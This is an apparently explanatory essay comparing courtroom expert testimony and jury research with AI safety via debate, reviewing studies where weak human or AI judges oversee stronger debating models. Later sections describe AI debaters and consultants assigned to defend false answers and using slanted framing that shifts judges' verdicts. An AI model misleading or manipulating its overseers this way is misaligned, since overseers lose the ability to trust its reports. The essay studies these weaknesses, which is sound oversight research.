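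Lawyers show the same tendency. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2019), Spamann randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome were substantially biased towards their own side. A review article, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence and affects their beliefs, motivations and emotions. If so, a lawyer briefing an expert may give a slanted account of the case and sincerely believe it.

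Taking a side can distort the testimony of ordinary witnesses too. Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), warned that a witness preparing for trial may fill gaps in memory to match what the lawyer seems to expect, and later experience the additions as genuine memories. Cross-examination is less likely to expose these additions than a deliberate lie, because the witness believes them.

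### Do two presenters protect a biased judge?

Fuller had argued that two advocates keep a case open when a lone investigator would settle on an answer too early. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested part of this claim in 1972. They asked college students to judge a man who had used force after someone assaulted him in a tavern. The students heard 50 short factual statements, half suggesting that he had acted lawfully and half suggesting that he hadn't.

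According to a 1977 book review by Diamond and Zeisel, the researchers first gave half the students a reason to expect guilt by telling them about similar cases, most of which involved unlawful force. Then either one person presented all 50 statements, or a prosecutor presented the unfavourable ones and a defence lawyer the favourable ones.

Students who had not been led to expect guilt reached similar verdicts whether they heard a single presenter or opposing advocates. Among those who had, significantly more voted to convict after hearing a single presenter. The difference was largest halfway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect an advocate to be partial and discount what the advocate says, but listen less critically to someone who seems balanced.

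Damaska doubted that the experiment had much to do with finding the truth. The students weren't asked to decide which statements were true, so he thought they had heard something more like closing arguments than evidence. The case also had no correct answer, so students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been resisting the right verdict. Someone who fears convicting the innocent might still value that resistance, but it would reduce the total number of errors only if the expectation was misleading.

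The experiment also did not test the part of Fuller's argument about investigation, because nobody investigated anything and every student heard the same 50 statements. The single presenter was neutral and had no early theory to defend. Diamond and Zeisel also objected that the researchers had exaggerated the difference between the two legal systems, since lawyers on the European continent also argue for their clients and suggest evidence. The result does support a narrower claim that is still useful for AI debate, which is that the same information can have less effect on a prejudiced judge who knows that each speaker has a side.

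### Who searches harder?

A year later, the same researchers published *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), a study of the search for evidence. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar tavern case, with five chances to buy facts using points. Each additional fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that leftover points would raise their pay, so the points they spent stood in for an investigator's time and effort.

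Half the students were partisans. They had to advance one party's interests, and part of their pay supposedly depended on the verdict. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought to favour that student's side.

When only 25% of the facts favoured their client, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, against about 20 for neutral students in the same position. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, partisans did not buy statistically significantly more facts than neutral students. Lind and colleagues think neutral students stopped once they felt sure what had happened, while partisans who were losing kept looking for something to help them win.

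The students then chose which facts to pass on. Neutral students passed on nearly the same mixture they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers then paired the students to see what a judge would have received.

| Who gathered the facts | Balanced evidence (50–50) | Uneven evidence (25–75) |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | About 50–50 | About 25–75 |
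| One partisan and one neutral student | 60–40 for the partisan's side | 33–67 if the partisan had the weaker side, 12–88 if the stronger |
| Two opposing partisans | About 50–50 | About 36–64 |

With two partisans, the judge got an accurate picture of balanced evidence, although each side had hidden half of what it knew. With uneven evidence, the weaker side looked stronger than it was, largely because it bought more facts. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 were favourable. The one with the strong case bought only 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each passes on only the favourable facts, the weaker side supplies 7 of the 20 facts the judge hears, or 35%. It would have supplied 25% if both had bought the same number. Hiding facts therefore did little damage by itself, because both sides did it. Lind and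 colleagues attribute the distortion to the weaker side's longer search, since partisans with favourable evidence stopped at about the same point as neutral students.

The partisans' extra effort didn't give the judge more information, either. Every kind of pair gave the judge an average of between 18 and 20 different facts, and the differences between kinds of pairs weren't statistically significant. The losing side found more, but both sides withheld much of what they found.

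Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the tilt towards the underdog, because early evidence may be unrepresentative by chance. If the full evidence in the solvent case is evenly balanced but the first few studies favour the manufacturer, neutral investigators might stop too soon, while the woman's lawyer has a reason to keep looking. The researchers also acknowledged that if the first studies are representative, the contest makes a strong case look weaker than it is.

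Their experiment could show the tilt in the evidence but not the benefit of searching further, because the researchers had fixed the proportion of favourable facts in advance. However many facts a student with a weak case bought, only about a quarter were favourable. In a real search that had begun unluckily, further work would turn up a better mixture, and the searcher could discover that the early evidence was misleading.

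Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had a single case, while a busy lawyer has many. Faced with bad early evidence, a real lawyer might settle and spend the time on a client with better prospects, so the extra effort could disappear. There were also only eight pairs of opposing partisans for the uneven evidence, and Lind and colleagues formed some of these pairs afterwards from students who had never faced each other.

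A smaller finding, more encouraging for the contest, is that partisans passed along somewhat more unfavourable evidence when they thought their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated students had mistaken unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel offered another explanation, that an advocate who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. If that is right, expecting a partisan opponent can itself improve disclosure.

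Neither experiment involved a fact that one party knew and wanted to keep from the other, such as the manufacturer's unpublished rat study. Anyone willing to spend the points could buy more facts. The results therefore can't show how well an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure uncovers a secret.

### What an opponent can and can't put right

These experiments suggest that a contest deals better with missing evidence than with slanted judgment. If the woman's epidemiologist leaves out a study, the manufacturer's toxicologist can produce it. But if both have read the same study and she finds it slightly more convincing because of who hired her, he can only offer his own reading, which may be slanted the other way.

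Two experts' slants cancel out only if they are equal and opposite. If a fair PCL-R score is 25 and the experts give 23.5 and 26.5, a judge who takes the average gets it right. McAuliff and Arter did not find this symmetry. With the better interview, the prosecution's experts changed what they emphasised while the defence's did not, and both sides tended to notice flaws more than strengths. A judge who averages the opinions of two such experts may get the wrong answer.

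The gain from partisan search also appeared only when the early evidence was unfavourable, and it is worth having when that evidence was misleading. A neutral investigator seems preferable when the facts are easy to find but hard to interpret, because extra searching adds little and taking sides can distort the interpretation. The case for two partisans is stronger when important facts, such as those in a timesheet or a laboratory record, are hard to find but easy to understand. Expert testimony often involves evidence that is hard both to find and to interpret, so these experiments don't settle which procedure is better in general.

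In the AI debates that Michael and colleagues ran, both debaters had the same limits on how much they could write and quote. That prevents one side from winning by volume, but it creates a different problem from the one Lind and colleagues found. The judge can't tell how one-sided the evidence is unless a debater points it out and the judge has some way to check. If three-quarters of the relevant passages support one answer, each debater can still fill its allowance with favourable quotations, and the judge will see about as many on each side.

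## Can jurors tell which expert is right?

A slanted opinion misleads jurors only if they don't notice the slant or don't allow for it. Psychologists have tested two of the safeguards named in *Daubert*, cross-examination and contrary evidence, on mock jurors. Mock jurors read or watch a trial prepared for research and say how they would decide it.

### When two experts make jurors doubt both

These experiments usually compare two versions of an expert's testimony, one based on a sound study and the other on a flawed one. A safeguard that produces sensitivity lowers jurors' trust in only the flawed version, while one that produces scepticism lowers their trust in both.

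Suppose that 60% of jurors accept a study when no opposing expert testifies, whether the study is sound or flawed. An opposing expert who makes jurors sensitive to the study's quality might cut acceptance of the flawed version to 20% and leave the sound one at 60%. One who makes them generally sceptical might cut both to 40%. A researcher who tested only the flawed version would see acceptance fall in both cases, and in the second might wrongly conclude that the jurors had learned to spot bad science.

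Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert tested cross-examination in *Reasoning about Scientific Evidence* (1999). Undergraduates judged a hostile work environment case in which an expert testified about research. In some versions the research had poor construct validity, meaning it didn't measure what it claimed to measure. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of research on juries, reports that cross-examination did not make the students more sensitive to the quality of the testimony.

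Kovera reviews the later work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, and the results are mixed. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. The missing control group may be easier to explain because many jurors already partly understand the problem. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

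Many lawyers wouldn't ask the right questions. When Kovera and her colleagues showed attorneys either a sound study or a flawed one, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, and they questioned the sound study's validity as often as the flawed one's. Jurors can learn little from lawyers who attack good and bad studies alike. Opposing experts are more helpful, since Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that they identify the flaws in weak research when asked to testify against it.

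Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (2008), tested whether jurors can use what an opposing expert tells them. Members of the public read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which the defence called an expert on how suggestible witnesses are. The researchers varied whether that expert's research was sound and what opposing testimony the jurors read. Some read none, some read testimony from a standard prosecution expert, and some read testimony from a prosecution expert who criticised the first expert's methods.

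Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony became sceptical and voted to convict more often. The effect was the same whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. Hans notes that jurors did recognise the difference between the stronger and weaker evidence, but the opposing expert did not make them better at telling the two apart.

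Kovera traces the scepticism to two rules of thumb. Jurors who hear experts disagree tend to think that experts are hired guns, and that scientists in the field have reached no consensus. The second inference is already doubtful when lawyers choose the experts. It would be worse in an AI debate with assigned answers, because the debaters disagree about every question, even those that scientists settled long ago. A judge who treats disagreement as a sign of doubt would drift towards 50% confidence on every question.

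In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, an opposing expert made jurors sensitive to scientific quality. The expert used a visual demonstration to show them the flaws in the disputed study and explain why these undermined its conclusion. Training might also help. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* cites research suggesting that people can learn to judge scientific quality in more sophisticated ways.

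### Credentials, fees and difficult language

When jurors can't follow an expert's argument, they may rely on the expert's credentials instead. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel tested this in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996) by showing mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. The researchers varied one expert's credentials and how complex his language was. Strong credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was hard to follow. When he spoke plainly, jurors relied mainly on what he said.

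*The Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) found that jurors tended to dislike and disbelieve experts who charged high fees and testified often, mostly when the testimony was complex. An expert's fee is some evidence of bias, but it doesn't show which of two well-paid experts is right.

In an AI debate, the judge often can't compare the debaters' credentials or fees, but when she can't follow an argument, she may still judge it by its length or tone.

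Jurors also bring their own opinions. In an early experiment that Hans describes, researchers gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters crime. Each group thought the study that supported its view was more convincing, and the mixed evidence left the two groups further apart. In the tavern experiment by Thibaut and his colleagues, opposing advocates instead weakened the effect of the students' prior expectation. But the students had acquired that expectation a few minutes earlier, whereas people may have held their views on the death penalty for years.

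Sometimes both sides explain the evidence to the jury incorrectly. Suppose that 1,000 people could have left blood at a crime scene and that 1% of people would match it by chance. About ten innocent people would match along with the guilty one, so a defendant who matches has about a one in 11 chance of being the source, based on the match alone. Hans describes two common errors with such figures. A prosecutor may claim that the 1% figure means a 99% chance of guilt, while a defence lawyer may tell jurors to ignore the match because many other people would also match. Yet the match has raised the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 11. A juror who accepts either side's account, or settles halfway between them, will be wrong.

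### Real juries may do better

Hans is more optimistic about real juries than the mock-jury experiments might suggest. In several studies, trial judges recorded how they would have decided cases that a jury was hearing. In the best known, which Kalven and Zeisel published in 1966, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. They disagreed about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. Hans argues that if jurors were getting lost in difficult evidence, they would disagree with judges more often in complex cases.

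That argument depends on the judges understanding the evidence better than the jurors. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of US federal judges majored in science or technology. In Kovera's experiments, judges were as willing to admit flawed research as sound research. If a confident expert misleads judge and jury in the same way, they will agree and both be wrong.

Shari Diamond and her colleagues got more direct evidence by studying 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. Only about 15 (5.8%) of the 257 questions jurors asked experts concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Videotapes of the deliberations showed jurors trying to work out whether the experts' claims were accurate. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. This is evidence against the idea that jurors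 mainly go by an expert's manner and titles, although jurors who ask sensible questions may still fail to recognise a wrong answer.

Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely. He considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one of the other two trials, an expert for a group of asbestos plaintiffs testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jury compensated all the plaintiffs as if they would become as ill as the sickest one. The defence had called nobody to explain that the disease varies from person to person. Lempert blamed the lawyers more than the jurors. The case supports the view that a contest works badly when one side leaves an important claim unanswered.

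Some recent experiments also show opposing experts having more effect. Hans describes one by Mitchell and Garrett (2021) in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print excluded the defendant, or that it was too poor for anyone to tell. A defence expert who talked about methods and error rates had less effect. In another experiment, testimony about the limits of research on firearms examination reduced a prosecution expert's influence. But reducing an expert's influence is an improvement only if the expert deserved less. A defence expert who can neutralise a bad fingerprint match may also be able to neutralise a good one, in which case jurors would be more sceptical of fingerprint evidence but no better at judging it.

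### Two experts, one of them paid to mislead

Studying juries is difficult mainly because nobody knows the correct verdict. Boudreau and McCubbins avoided this problem in their 2008 experiments by giving people mathematics questions. Of the studies of expert testimony described here, these experiments are the closest human forerunner of AI debate. The 324 participants, students at a large public university, had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a question from the SAT, a US college entrance test. They won 50 cents if they were right, lost 50 cents if they were wrong, and neither won nor lost money if they left the question blank.

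A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two participants at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and had each tell the rest "a" or "b". One of these experts earned 50 cents for every participant who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't, and the other's payments were the reverse. With the usual 11 people answering, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Everyone knew that the two had opposite interests and that either could lie, but not which expert was paid for correct answers. The pair changed with every problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

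Under the theory of cheap talk, the listeners should have ignored both experts, and they mostly gained little from hearing them. Participants who heard the two statements earned about six cents more per problem than the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, but they gave significantly more correct answers. Guessing might explain why the two measures differ. Someone who guesses instead of leaving a problem blank will be right about half the time, which raises the number of correct answers but earns nothing on average.

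Nearly all the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Participants earned about 25 cents more than the control group on these problems, and the gain in earnings disappeared without them. Participants seem to have assumed that two experts with opposite interests must be right when they give the same answer. This assumption was usually safe, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

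According to the paper's abstract, competition "induces enough truth telling to allow jurors to improve their decisions", but according to its results section, competition by itself "tends not to help". When Boudreau and McCubbins summarised the experiments a year later, they gave the more cautious conclusion.

The benefit also depended on experts acting against their own interests, since some students who gained from other people's mistakes confirmed the right answer anyway. A debater trained to win wouldn't do that, and if researchers assign the debaters opposite answers, the one given the wrong answer has no option to confirm the right one.

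In another version of the experiment, the experts gave reasons for their answers in up to three statements each. They could choose from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own, and could reply to each other but not change their answers. In some sessions, each statement cost the expert $1. The participants then read a transcript. The expert whose interests matched the participants' always told the truth and the other always lied, so the answers alone gave the participants no information. The participants still did better than the control group, so they could learn something from the reasons.

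Boudreau and McCubbins also tried penalties and checks. Under a penalty, an expert paid a fixed amount for each lie. Under a check, the experimenter replaced any false statement with the correct answer before participants saw it, either every time or half the time. The table shows how much more participants earned per problem than people working alone.

| What the experts could do or faced | Extra earnings per problem |
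|---|---|
| State an answer only | 6 cents (not significant) |
| Exchange reasons for free | 13 cents |
| Exchange reasons at $1 a time | 15 cents |
| Pay $1 for every lie | 23 cents |
| Pay $15 for every lie | 29 cents |
| Face a 50% chance of a check | 1 cent (not significant) |
| Face a 50% chance of a check, and pay $1 if caught | 19 cents |
| Face a certain check | 24 cents |
| Face a certain check, and pay $2 if caught | 34 cents |

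A $1 penalty worked nearly as well as a $15 one, although a successful lie could earn an expert far more than $1. A lie earns money only if it changes people's answers, so an expert who expects most people to solve the problem anyway has little reason to risk the dollar. A 50% chance of being checked did not make experts more truthful unless they also had to pay when caught.

Boudreau and McCubbins compare the penalties with those for perjury and the checks with cross-examination. The comparison is generous to the courts. Their experimenter knew the correct answer and replaced every lie she checked with the truth, while a cross-examiner can only try to persuade the jury that a statement is false. Someone supervising an AI debate about an open question couldn't apply these penalties or checks either, because they would need to know the answer already. The exchange of reasons is the only addition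 that doesn't require knowing the answer, and it helped less than most of the others. In one of the researchers' models, its advantage over bare statements was not statistically significant when the reasons were free (*p* = 0.08).

### Weak judges and hard problems

AI debate has to work for judges who know much less than the debaters. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reanalyzed the same experiments to see who had benefited, and on which problems. They split participants at the median SAT math score. The stronger half scored 680 to 800, and the weaker half 450 to 660. They called a problem hard if fewer than half the control group solved it. The figures below are their estimates of earnings per problem, in cents. One is higher than the 50 cents anyone could actually earn because the estimates come from a statistical model.

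| Condition | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two bare statements | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons at $1 a time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Certain check | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

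Bare statements left the weaker participants well behind the stronger ones. Boudreau and McCubbins report that penalties, checks and the exchange of reasons all closed the gap. This is a fair description of the penalties, which reduced the difference to between one and four cents. It is misleading for the exchange of reasons, because the weaker participants still earned seven or 11 cents less than the stronger ones, compared with seven cents less when everyone worked alone. The gap "closed" only in the sense that it was no longer statistically significant. Exchanging reasons raised both groups' earnings by roughly similar amounts, so the weaker group still benefited.

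The difference between easy and hard problems was harder to reduce. Penalties and checks narrowed it in some conditions but not others, and with a 50% chance of a check and no penalty, people lost money on hard problems. Hearing the experts exchange reasons helped no more on hard problems than hearing bare statements. Participants earned 12 cents with the reasons and 13 without them, so the whole advantage of hearing arguments came from easy problems. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that on hard problems most people couldn't follow the reasons, or that the experts just accused each other of lying.

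This is bad news for AI debate, because a judge who is far less capable than the debaters will find most of the questions hard. Those are the questions people want to use debate for, and in this study the arguments didn't help on them. The closest comparison to such a judge would be weaker participants working on hard problems, but Boudreau and McCubbins don't report separate results for that group.

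The experts in the experiment were also much worse at explaining than an AI debater should be. They were students who had seen the correct answer but might not have known how to derive it. Each could make only three statements, and the participants had a minute to read the transcript and decide. Nothing encouraged the experts to narrow their disagreement to one small step, as AI debate is meant to do. So the experiment shows that hearing both sides doesn't automatically make a hard problem easier, but it is a weak test of a debate designed to make it easier. The participants also had an advantage over jurors, who can't check most claims about toxicology the way a student can check a line of algebra.

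### Trials in which nobody objected

Researchers can rarely check a trial's verdict against the truth, but DNA testing has let them do so for a small group of trials. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, studied people whom US juries had convicted of serious crimes and whom DNA tests later cleared. They identified 156 whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of these trials (60%), a prosecution analyst had given invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data to support them. The 72 analysts responsible came from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few bad analysts can't explain the pattern.

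Gary Dotson's case shows how such testimony could sound convincing. A jury convicted him of rape in 1979. The prosecution's analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. The analyst didn't mention that the woman also had type B blood. Her fluids were mixed into the sample and could have hidden the man's blood type, so the test couldn't exclude anyone. Dotson's accuser later said she had invented the attack, and DNA testing then cleared him.

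According to Garrett and Neufeld, defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about invalid testimony and rarely had experts of their own. In the few cases where someone challenged the evidence, judges seldom acted. Jurors usually heard only one expert, so these trials are better evidence of what happens without an opposing expert than of whether jurors can choose between two. An opposing expert in Dotson's trial could have asked for the woman's blood type, and jurors would have needed very little biology to understand why the answer mattered.

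Garrett and Neufeld warn against treating 60% as the rate of invalid testimony in criminal trials generally. They studied only trials that ended in a wrongful conviction. Most were rape cases from the 1980s, and they had no comparable set of trials that reached the right verdict. They therefore couldn't tell how often juries hear invalid testimony and reject it, or how often a competent challenge would have changed the result.

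## Can judges of AI debates tell which side is right?

Researchers have run AI debates on questions with known answers and counted how often judges pick the right side. In most of these experiments, the researchers told existing models, or sometimes people, which answer to argue for, but did not train them to win.

### When only the debaters can read the text

The early experiments used reading tests in which the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted from a story. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AIs also helped, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive. *AI Debate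 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who couldn't see the story answered up to 88% of the questions correctly in Khan's experiment.

In a debate about a hidden text, the debaters can help a judge by finding passages the judge couldn't otherwise read and by disputing what those passages mean. Trials also bring jurors evidence they would never have found, but Learned Hand objected that jurors can't interpret the evidence once they have it. To test his objection in AI debates, researchers need a judge who can already see everything the debaters see.

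Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind with AI models as judges. They used nine sets of 128 questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

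Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better with debate than alone, but no better than when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone. Much of the earlier success therefore probably came from giving judges evidence they couldn't see, which is little indication of whether they can weigh it. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the weak results: companies train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. That explanation wouldn't apply to human judges.

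### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They assessed claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. The judges gave an answer, then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite published sources. The consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned to defend the wrong answer.

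| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In their summary, the researchers report that debate brought a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges and a 4.7-point improvement for sceptical ones. These figures compare judges' final accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The mainstream figure is larger because consultants misled mainstream judges more often. The 4.7-point gap wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13).

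Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always saying "50%", and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better.

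Many people had made up their minds about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues (October 2026) instead chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false, and had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defend them in three turns of up to 100 words.

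In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research before concluding that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement said Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, so there was a market to restrict. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could see that these claims conflicted but had no source to consult, because this experiment had no software for verifying quotations.

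The study had 507 participants, but its main result comes from the 92 who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who talked to a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group began below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people guessing again. But the changes in their answers suggest that they learned something. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had begun wrong (41%) or right (44%). So people tended to follow the consultant, but they were more selective about what they accepted from a debate.

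The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and by a rough calculation, groups this small would differ that much by chance about a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues also asked another 89 people about a related subtopic after the debate, to test whether their learning carried over. They got 58.4% right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Subject experts did not verify the statements, and one that the researchers count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is open to dispute.

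Both studies suggest that people do somewhat better after a debate than before it, even when they start with the wrong idea. But the judges were still wrong 30% of the time in one study and 42% in the other. If a company based rewards on such verdicts, it would often reward the wrong debater.

### A critic for a judge who can see the work

An opponent may be more useful when the judge has something to check. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal (May 2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its answer. A copy of that model, the critic, then agrees or disagrees. The judge, a weaker model that can see the problem and the answer, decides whether the answer is correct.

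The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer picks an answer and defends it without a critic. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 75% but its macro-F1 is only 43%.

The last two columns of the table show how often, among correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just relying on what the speakers said.

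| Problems | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
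| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections as testimony. The judge even did less of its own checking when there was a critic. Jurors make much the same mistake when they hear an expert criticise a study and never look at the study themselves.

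Whether the critic made a difference depended on whether it knew something that the judge didn't. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough, since models had that advantage in all five pairings and the critic still made no difference in two.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Since both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, the results can't show which one matters more. Those three were also the most capable pairings, so both conditions may partly reflect general ability. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. A simpler one reduced the first pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

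Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. This counts against the idea that the exchange itself exposes falsehood. But these debates had only two rounds of speeches, and no rule forced the debaters to narrow their dispute, so we can't infer much from the result about designs such as prover-estimator debate.

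The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. Lawyers don't usually hire an expert to testify that the other side is right, so this arrangement is closer to a court asking for a second opinion than to a dispute between hired experts. The gains are good evidence that independent criticism helps, but weaker evidence that making someone argue the opposite side does.

Carro and colleagues did assign opposite sides, and their results with AI judges were worse than those with people. After reading debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models could probably answer most of the questions correctly already, so debates could correct few of their errors and might lead them to new ones.

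The researchers also instructed models to adopt a true or false general belief before judging. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 judges slightly further towards whichever belief they had adopted. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief, rising from 50.3% to 60.1% overall. These results are hard to interpret, because a judge told to hold a false belief may stick to it just to follow the instruction.

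Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate, but they didn't vary the gap systematically. Debate helped their human judges, for whom they presume the gap was largest, but not their weakest AI judges. The size of the gap therefore can't explain the results by itself.

### When one side argues in a slanted way

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether presentation alone can change a verdict. They had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story with a known solution. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side present its case in a slanted way. In half of these, the slanted side was the one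 with the true answer.

The slant moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have chosen that side. The slant helped both right and wrong sides, even though an opponent could reply.

This figure may not apply to AI debates in general. The researchers first showed the debates to six AI models and kept a slanted version only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the other, so the versions they kept were already likely to sway a judge. They tried four techniques, and none had a statistically significant effect alone. They also told the debaters to use these techniques, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them. Only one side used a slant in each debate. If both did, the effects might cancel out,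 as they may when two hired experts lean equally far in opposite directions.

People who noticed the slant seemed to resist it. The 88 who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about slant only after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this gap to speaking order, but it could equally be due to differences between the stories. There were only four, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may have been easier. Together, the figures imply that people found the culprit only a little more than half the time. Nobody judged the stories without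 a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest were right 46% of the time. This might mean that judges should look for such evidence, or that the clearer mysteries happened to contain more of it.

### Would a jury do better than a single judge?

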